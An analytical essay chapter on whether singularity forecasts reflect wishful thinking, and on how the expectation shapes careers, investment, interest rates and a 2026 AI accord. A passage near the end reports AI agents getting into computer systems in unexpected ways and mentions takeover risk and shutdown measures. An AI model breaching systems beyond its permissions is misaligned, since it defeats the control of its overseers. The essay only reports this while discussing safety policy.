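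A sounder version of the argument depends on whether people would hold the belief whatever the evidence was. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2040, and a well-informed forecaster tells you it will happen. If she would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 30 per cent of the time when it was false, you should raise your estimate to 75 per cent. If she has a mild bias, and the figures are 95 and 60 per cent, you should still raise it to about 61. If she wants AGI so badly that she would say so 90 per cent of the time in either case, her opinion is worthless as evidence and you should stay at 50, but her wish is never a reason to go lower.

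A forecaster's wish for the singularity matters only where readers rely on her judgement. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) recommend judging a non-expert's prediction without knowing who made it or, if that is impossible, asking whether it would be as convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. This works well for an argument that anyone can check. But they also found that many experts gave dates based on little more than their own feelings, and even a forecast based on computer speeds depends on someone's judgement that speed is what matters.

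Kurzweil's date of 2045, for example, depends on his largely unexplained judgement about how much computing power would amount to a singularity. A wish could have influenced that judgement, but if it did, it led him to a date less favourable to him. He could have picked the early 2030s, when he will be in his mid-eighties, but he picked a year in which he would be 97.

Doubters may have motives too. A professional whose status depends on rare expertise has a reason to hope that machines will not soon match it, and anyone who thinks superintelligence would kill us all has a far stronger reason to hope it is impossible. Yudkowsky's forecast offers him no comfort about death. A critic could reply that the forecast still makes him important, because he is trying to warn humanity in time. That may be so, but a wish to matter would explain hope and dread equally well, so we could not use it to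 decide which forecasts to distrust.

### Dates that fall just before death

The best-known claim about wishful predictions began with Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who noticed that some of her colleagues expected to upload their minds just in time to avoid dying. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of uploading and compared the dates with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every predictor. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, Kevin Kelly generalised this into a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime.

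Maes did not keep her data. Kelly gathered a new list and found that half of the predictors expected the singularity before they died, on the generous assumption that they would all live to 100. This is much weaker than what Maes reported. Dates clustered just before the predictors' deaths would be suspicious, but a date within one's own lifetime is not suspicious by itself, since a thirty-year-old who expects AGI in 2060 has given such a date.

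Armstrong and Sotala looked for a cluster of predictions around the time the predictor could expect to die. They used a database of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Twelve of these, or 22 per cent, fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that death, about nine would have fallen in the same period. The difference is too small to mean much.

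AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a later check. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, thirty-year-olds would put it about fifty years away and seventy-year-olds about ten, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. This check adds less evidence than a new sample would, because it and the earlier check used versions of the same database.

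Neither check quite tests what Maes noticed. Human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying. Mind uploading or the singularity might, and AI Impacts accepts that the law may still hold for predictions about those. The database also includes many people with no particular wish to live forever, and their answers could hide a strong effect among the few who do want to. Maes may therefore have been right about her colleagues. Kurzweil's forecast for ageing fits her pattern, since he expects medicine to start extending lives faster than people age in about 2032, when he will be 84.

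The database did contain a different cluster. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A forecast of about twenty years makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but is unlikely to embarrass them before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence of a preference for such dates. This possible bias is still a more serious worry than fear of death, because a forecaster who would answer "twenty years" in any decade is ignoring the evidence.

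### Whether the dates move

Forecasters who follow the evidence should sometimes move their predicted dates later as well as earlier. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. Several of its members fear what they are predicting, so wishful thinking would have led them to keep their dates late.

In each new round of the AI Impacts surveys, AI researchers as a group expected a shorter wait for machines that beat people at every task. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also raised, within nine months, its expectations of AI's impact. Repeated changes in one direction suggest that forecasters are adjusting too slowly, because if they had already used all the evidence, they could not guess which way their forecasts would move next. But the researchers' mistake was to expect AI too late, and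 we would expect wishful thinking to produce the opposite mistake. The falling wait also shows that they were not simply answering "twenty years" each time.

Kurzweil does worst on this test, because he has kept the date of 2045 even though computing has become cheaper more slowly than his formula implied. He could still be right, but his confidence should not make us much more confident in the prediction.

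### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists have done little work on the singularity itself. The most relevant studies concern mind uploading, life extension and cryonics (freezing people just after death so that future medicine might revive them). None of the studies described here tested whether people who fear death expect the singularity sooner.

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues found in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018) that people more anxious about death judged uploading more favourably. According to *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a post about the paper, they also found that older people condemned it more than younger people did. Older people are closer to death but may fear it less, as they did in a Swiss survey described below, so this finding could still fit the idea that fear of death makes uploading attractive.

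A larger study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), also looked at the wish to matter. It asked 1,007 people to read a story in which tiny robots copy a scientist's brain into a computer and his body dies, then to rate their moral approval from 1 to 7. The average was 4.58 among people who thought death was the end, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among people who believed in some kind of afterlife. People who felt more strongly that their lives mattered tended to approve less (correlation −0.19).

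These results fit the idea that uploading appeals most to people who have no other hope of survival or significance. But the effects are small, with the measures sharing less than 4 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory because they had not registered them in advance. The study also measured approval of a fictional scientist, and someone can approve of what he did without believing that it will ever be possible.

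Surveys about cryonics address the question more directly because respondents said both whether they wanted it and whether they thought it would work. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) analysed 1,478 responses, and *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) had 249. The table gives the correlations between people's answers.

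| Answers compared | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of death, and interest in cryonics | 0.03, not significant | 0.21 |
| Fear of death, and thinking cryonics has a good chance of working | no figure | not significant |
| Wanting a much longer life, and thinking it has a good chance of working | 0.21 | not significant |
| Interest in cryonics, and thinking it has a good chance of working | no figure | 0.42 |

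Fear of death had at most a weak link with wanting cryonics, and the Swiss data show no clear link with believing in it. Even the Swiss figure of 0.21 is uncertain, because Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues call it significant in one passage and non-significant in another. The link between wanting cryonics and believing in it is larger, at 0.42, but people may believe in cryonics because they want it or want it because they think it works.

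The American link between wanting a longer life and expecting cryonics to work is better evidence of wishful thinking, though it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Similarly, people who agreed that death is natural or inevitable were more likely to think cryonics would fail (a correlation of 0.23). Part of this correlation comes from the wording, because one of the statements, that science will never change the inevitability of death, is itself a forecast. Still, what people want may affect their doubts roughly as much as their hopes.

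Everyone who wrote the two surveys worked for organizations that promote or provide cryonics. The American respondents had also answered an advertisement that mentioned "brain freezing", which probably attracted people who already had opinions about it.

A correlation cannot show that fear causes belief, so psychologists have tried to test this by reminding people of death and checking whether they then defend their view of the world more strongly. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* cites an analysis of 164 such studies, which found a moderate average effect (a correlation of 0.35). But *Not so terrifying after all?* (2023) reports failed attempts to reproduce such effects, so the average may be too high.

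In an experiment that Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues cite, the prospect of medical life extension reduced atheists' fear of death, while the prospect of an afterlife did not. This is some evidence that the hope of life extension is comforting, but it doesn't show whether anyone believes in life extension because of that comfort.

People also have other reasons for liking or disliking these technologies. Laakasuo et al. (2021) found in *The dark path to eternal life* that more manipulative people approved more strongly of mind uploading. Lifshin, Helm and colleagues note in *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* that women and more religious people have usually favoured indefinite life extension less.

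AI Impacts suggests a much more direct test, checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. It already surveys AI researchers about both, so the test would take almost no extra work. A strong link would not prove wishful thinking, because researchers who expect AI to be easy to build might also expect it to be easy to control. Finding no link would be good evidence that hope does not influence their predicted dates.

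### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Motives may matter more at AI companies, where people can gain money and status from the technology they are predicting. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers to talk about AI that does AI research, and in August and September 2025 they interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

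Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher thought the change would be gradual. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

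Company researchers may know more. They see new models before anyone else, and one former company researcher described watching sceptics' earlier arguments turn out to be false. If this explains the disagreement, outsiders who see the same data should move towards the insiders' view. One case that fits is METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, in which outside researchers concluded that progress had sped up. The career advice group 80,000 Hours judges in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that company staff have been among the most accurate about recent progress, although still too optimistic.

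The companies may also attract people who already believe. Some interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the leading companies. If so, agreement inside a company is weaker evidence than it looks. If a hundred people joined because the same essay convinced them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the essay's argument. To measure this effect, someone would have to ask researchers for their forecasts before they joined and again a few years later.

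Self-interest could also distort judgement. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies depend on investors and can gain by exaggerating. The interviews were anonymous, which removes much of the reason to impress investors, but people can also deceive themselves when their careers and shares depend on a forecast. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Warning of such a risk is an odd way to sell a product, although a company may profit from a reputation for building something dangerously powerful.

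Academics have their own incentives to express doubt. A PhD student said that anyone who raised these ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described a culture in which people who do not criticize seem not to know enough. Academics there might express doubt whatever the evidence was, in which case we would learn as little from their doubts as from the enthusiasm of someone paid in shares.

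People who have left the companies could help separate these explanations, because they still know much of what they learned there but no longer depend on the salary. The four in this study had mixed views about how clear the path was. Their old jobs may have made them more confident, or doubters may be more likely to leave. Four people are too few to tell. Interviewees who knew Chinese AI research reported widespread scepticism there as well. Chinese companies also train advanced models, so if those reports are right, knowing the technology from the inside is not enough to produce the belief. Field and colleagues treat this evidence as speculative.

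The study can suggest explanations but cannot measure how much each one matters. The researchers did not choose participants at random. They recruited some because they had written papers on self-improvement, and some through a training programme in AI safety. They also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the answers into positions. Inside knowledge and self-selection both seem likely to play a part, and interest probably influences people on both sides too.

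### A former believer

George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma, used to expect a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to superintelligence. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he recalls that he got the idea from reading Yudkowsky and gave it up after trying to make things. When his company was making a device about as complicated as a mobile phone, suppliers sent the wrong parts and components failed for no obvious reason. Cheap shipping from China takes three weeks and making a chip takes three months, with people hardly involved, so faster thinking would not save much time.

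Hotz still thinks that machines, or some hybrid, will probably succeed humanity in the long term, and his blog is called "the singularity is nearer". But he now rejects the idea that enough intelligence can overcome any practical obstacle. He writes that seeing why this was wrong meant confronting deep beliefs about himself. He does not explain further, but one plausible reading is that the idea flatters clever people by implying that their best quality is the one that matters most.

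He has motives for his new view too. He wants people to run AI on their own computers without restrictions, and he fears that governments will use scenarios such as *AI 2040*, which he is attacking, to justify taking those computers away. His point about chips holds regardless of his motives, because anyone can check how long a factory takes to make a chip. It is a good argument against an explosion that needs new hardware at every step, but a much weaker one against an explosion in software, which could run on existing chips.

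## What the expectation does to careers, money and policy

People who expect a singularity choose jobs, investments and policies with it in mind. Their choices have effects even if the forecast is wrong, and some could help bring about a singularity.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Sociologists call the study of such effects the sociology of expectations. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful but it still needs funding. Once funders and rivals take a promise seriously, a laboratory has to show progress towards it to keep its funding. A company may act on a forecast that many of its own staff doubt, because it will fall behind if it ignores the promise and the others turn out to be right.

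Moore's law is a well-documented case of an expectation shaping an industry's plans. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted from a handful of data points that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that this required contributions from equipment makers, universities and research consortia, none of which could fully see what the others were doing. They needed a shared target, so the industry wrote Moore's curve into its official roadmap.

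A firm that builds machines for printing circuits gains little by finishing two years before the matching chemicals and design software are ready, and it loses customers if it finishes two years after them. It does best to aim for the same date as everyone else. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) conclude that the law held so well because people in industry, science and government judged their own and each other's work against its predictions and worked to meet them.

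Planning helped engineers make advances on schedule and in coordination, but only where physics allowed them. Moore himself changed the doubling time to two years in 1975, so the target also followed what engineers could do. The same industry expected processor clock speeds to keep rising, and Intel thought its Pentium 4 design would reach about 10 gigahertz. Heat kept it below 4, and even today's fastest desktop processors reach only about 6.

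Kevin Kelly discusses an older example on his blog, The Technium. A curve of rising speeds predicted a satellite in the late 1950s and a Moon landing soon afterwards, when even enthusiasts did not expect a landing before about 2000. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, as the curve had predicted. Kelly asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or the sign of a deeper trend. Soviet engineers were presumably not using the curve to plan their work, so shared planning explains this case less well than it explains Moore's law.

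Investors who believe the forecast can pay for more chips and researchers. Their belief doesn't change λ or β, the exponents in the research equation for duplicated work and for the growing difficulty of ideas, which determine whether AI progress can sustain itself. Their spending may therefore bring a given level of AI sooner without making an explosion possible. It also makes trends in AI harder to interpret. If capability stays on its curve partly because companies spend whatever that takes, the curve may bend when they can no longer increase their spending.

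### Joining, leaving and not saving

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, changed jobs twice in 2026 with the dangers of advanced AI in mind. He had spent three years training the base models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He resigned on 8 September, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he urged other researchers to demand different conditions and said that slowing the race might require agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some kinds of progress.

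Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested. His early exit is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still holds shares in OpenAI and had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He was objecting to where he thought the race would lead. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

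When people make career decisions because of a forecast, a public resignation is much easier to notice than a decision to join a company or stay at one. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin said that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars and their own careers because they believed another industrial revolution was coming soon.

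Some believers have also stopped saving for old age. Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he does not put money into a retirement account because he does not expect the world to be around. In January 2026 Musk said on a podcast that retirement savings would not matter in ten or twenty years because AI would make everything plentiful. There is no good count of how many people have acted on either view.

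Giving up saving is a bigger gamble than it may seem. At a return of 3 per cent above inflation, a dollar grows to $2.43 in thirty years. If there is a 50 per cent chance that money will be useless by then, the dollar is still worth $1.21 on average. The chance would have to exceed 59 per cent before the average fell below the original dollar (ignoring impatience and the fact that extra money matters less to people who are already rich). If the singularity does not come, a 35-year-old who skips ten years of saving $10,000 a year will have about $207,000 less at 65.

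The forecast can even be a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) considers people who build up wealth because they expect transformative AI. Someone who thinks machines will soon do all paid work may want to own some of them before their wages stop.

### Which spending depends on the forecast

Firms such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta issued almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August 2026, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that analysts link this borrowing to the construction of AI data centres. Much of the construction would make sense even if nobody expected a singularity, because a company that can sell all the computing it has will want more. Halperin mentions, for example, that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold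 in a year.

Chips also go out of date quickly. If a company borrows at 10 per cent to buy $1 billion of chips that stay useful for five years, it has to earn about $264 million a year from them, after running costs, to repay the loan in that time. A singularity in 2045 would come too late to help. Only present customers, or a belief that something extraordinary will happen within a few years, could justify the purchase.

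One way to tell whether an investment relies on future advances in AI is to ask whether it would still make money if AI stopped improving tomorrow. A data centre full of paying customers probably would, but an investment in Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, would not. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product and said that its first would be a safe superintelligence.

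Most spending on new models pays off only if the next model is enough better to sell, so it takes faith in further progress but not in an intelligence explosion. Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) argues that companies will earn a return on their AI spending only if they eventually cut jobs, and that they have not done so yet. If that is right, investors are betting on a good deal of automation, but on far less than a singularity.

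### From an essay on pace to an accord

In 2026 the people building AI began to ask publicly whether they should slow down. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared that year, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps are harder because no company can take them alone, and each company has the same reason to refuse as the people Chalmers questioned at West Point, who thought a rival would get there first.

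On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the arrangement binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president nevertheless praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. None of the listed measures limits the pace of AI development, which Coxon and Amodei had wanted to change.

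The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Researchers use the term for an intellect far beyond the best humans, but the order applies it to AI systems that already exist, so we can't treat its use in a government document as a sign that officials expect a singularity.

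On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories, who agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that date they also "will aim" to have independent board committees review whether they are complying, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Auditors will find it hard to be strict until someone settles what they should check, and the companies stressed that auditing standards still need work.

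Central bankers have also had to judge how AI will affect the economy. They set interest rates partly by estimating the natural rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that would neither stimulate the economy nor hold it back. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised his estimate modestly because of higher productivity and expects AI to push the rate up further. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold prices down, which would leave room for lower rates.

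### The interest-rate test

Barr's reasoning is a mild version of an argument that investors' belief in the singularity would show up in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year or kills everyone. People who expected either outcome would have little reason to save, because they would expect to be very rich or dead. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates (those above inflation).

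A standard equation shows the size of the effect:

r = ρ + m + γg

In the formula r = ρ + m + γg, r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth rate of consumption. γ is how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent, γ is 1, growth is 2 per cent and extinction is impossible, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If growth is 30 per cent instead, the rate is 31 per cent. Growth of 2 per cent with a 28 per cent yearly chance of extinction also gives 31 per cent, so we cannot tell from the rate whether investors expect rapid growth or extinction. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because the prospect of extinction lowers them while faster growth may raise or lower them.

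Chow and his co-authors support the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries. They find that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. The evidence is useful, but none of those economies was growing at anything like 30 per cent a year.

The test can detect confidence much better than suspicion. Suppose investors think there is some chance that, within thirty years, money will become worthless to them through either extinction or limitless plenty. If nothing else changes, a thirty-year bond has to pay this much more:

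| Chance within thirty years | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

If investors gave the singularity a 10 per cent chance of happening by the 2050s, the effect on the bond market would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements, but it would be hard to miss if most of them thought the singularity nearly certain.

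### What rates have done since

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument online, long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for thirty to fifty years or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen considerably. On 31 March 2026 Halperin put the US thirty-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, which he called high but within historical norms. By 23 November it was 3.19 per cent, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the ten-year rate on 2 December as 2.91 per cent. That is still well below the ten-year record of 4.41 per cent, set in January 2000.

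AI expectations almost certainly don't explain all of the rise in the thirty-year yield between March and November. If they did, the rise would match an extra 12 per cent chance of extinction or limitless plenty, by the calculation behind the table. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks rising yields may reflect an expected productivity boom, as Yasmin reports in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026). But Lotfi Karoui of the investment firm PIMCO points to AI investment itself. He says in Asianet Newsable's *AI Capex Cycle Is Pushing Real Yields Higher, Says PIMCO’s Lotfi Karoui* that AI companies compete with everyone else for a limited pool of capital, whether they borrow or spend their own profits. That competition would push rates up even if no lender believed in a singularity.

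The US government is also borrowing about 6 per cent of national output this year, and in September the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate for the first time in three years, as Mint's *The robust US economy powers through rate increases and rising bond yields* reports. Short-term yields have risen most, which fits these ordinary causes better than a distant singularity. Morningstar found in October that the two-year yield had risen 1.17 points during the year and the thirty-year yield only 0.49. If investors now expected a transformed or ruined world in the 2040s, the thirty-year yield should have risen more.

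*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how bond yields moved around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner, whereas the test predicts that yields would rise.

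Under the standard model, the average release led investors either to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points or to expect slightly slower growth. The first explanation is hard to believe if taken literally, because thirty such cuts add up to 2.9 points. Unless other news kept raising the estimate again, investors in 2022 must have put the chance at almost 3 per cent a year.

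Other explanations seem more plausible. AI may enrich wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy safe bonds. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the explanation is that faster growth would bring in more taxes and make government debt safer. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* suggests that people may save more because they do not know how AI will affect them. Any of these effects could hide a growing belief in rapid change.

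Christensen and Rudebusch also estimated that the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points on the days around AI releases, though it has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They found that none of AI news, government budgets or monetary policy explained the rise well. Their data end in 2025, so they cannot explain what happened in 2026.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory on the grounds that different kinds of economic growth can affect rates differently. If growth only brings more of what people already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. But if AI leads to a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to a life, and the treatment is expensive at first, people who see it coming should save more, and rates could fall. Many singularity enthusiasts hope for this kind of growth. The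 test therefore works better against the claim that investors confidently expect extinction or general abundance than against the hope for longer life.

### Present harms and early preparation

Gebru, Torres and other critics argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from harms AI already causes. For example, police have arrested innocent people after face recognition software misidentified them, and people use AI to make fake sexual images of classmates and colleagues.

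The evidence on whether fear of an AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms is mixed. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI destroying humanity made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still worried them more. But it is harder for a government to write rules for both problems than for a reader to worry about both. The December deadlines cover models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which OpenAI's agents had already done in July. None of the reported deadlines concerns false arrests or fake images.

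The usual reply is that preparation has to come early. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, even on fairly cautious assumptions, and that researchers have to solve the main problems before any AI takeover. Its results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk, so they support spending more but don't establish how much. The argument for preparing early doesn't depend on a singularity being likely. If it takes five years to train good auditors, and a self-sustaining acceleration would become obvious only a year or two before it mattered, a government that waits for clear signs won't have the auditors in time.

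This reply supports spending on safety but not the far larger sum spent on building AI faster, so critics who mainly object to the data centres can accept the whole argument for early preparation.

Early preparation can also be aimed at the wrong technology. Someone who read Kurzweil in 2005 might have spent ten years preparing for AI copied from brain scans, which nobody built. Independent audits, incident reports and reliable ways to shut a system down would have been useful for both that kind of AI and the kind that was built, and they can also protect people from the systems in use today. The criticism that preparation distracts from present harms therefore applies much less to these measures than to asking people to put up with those harms because superintelligence will soon make up for them.
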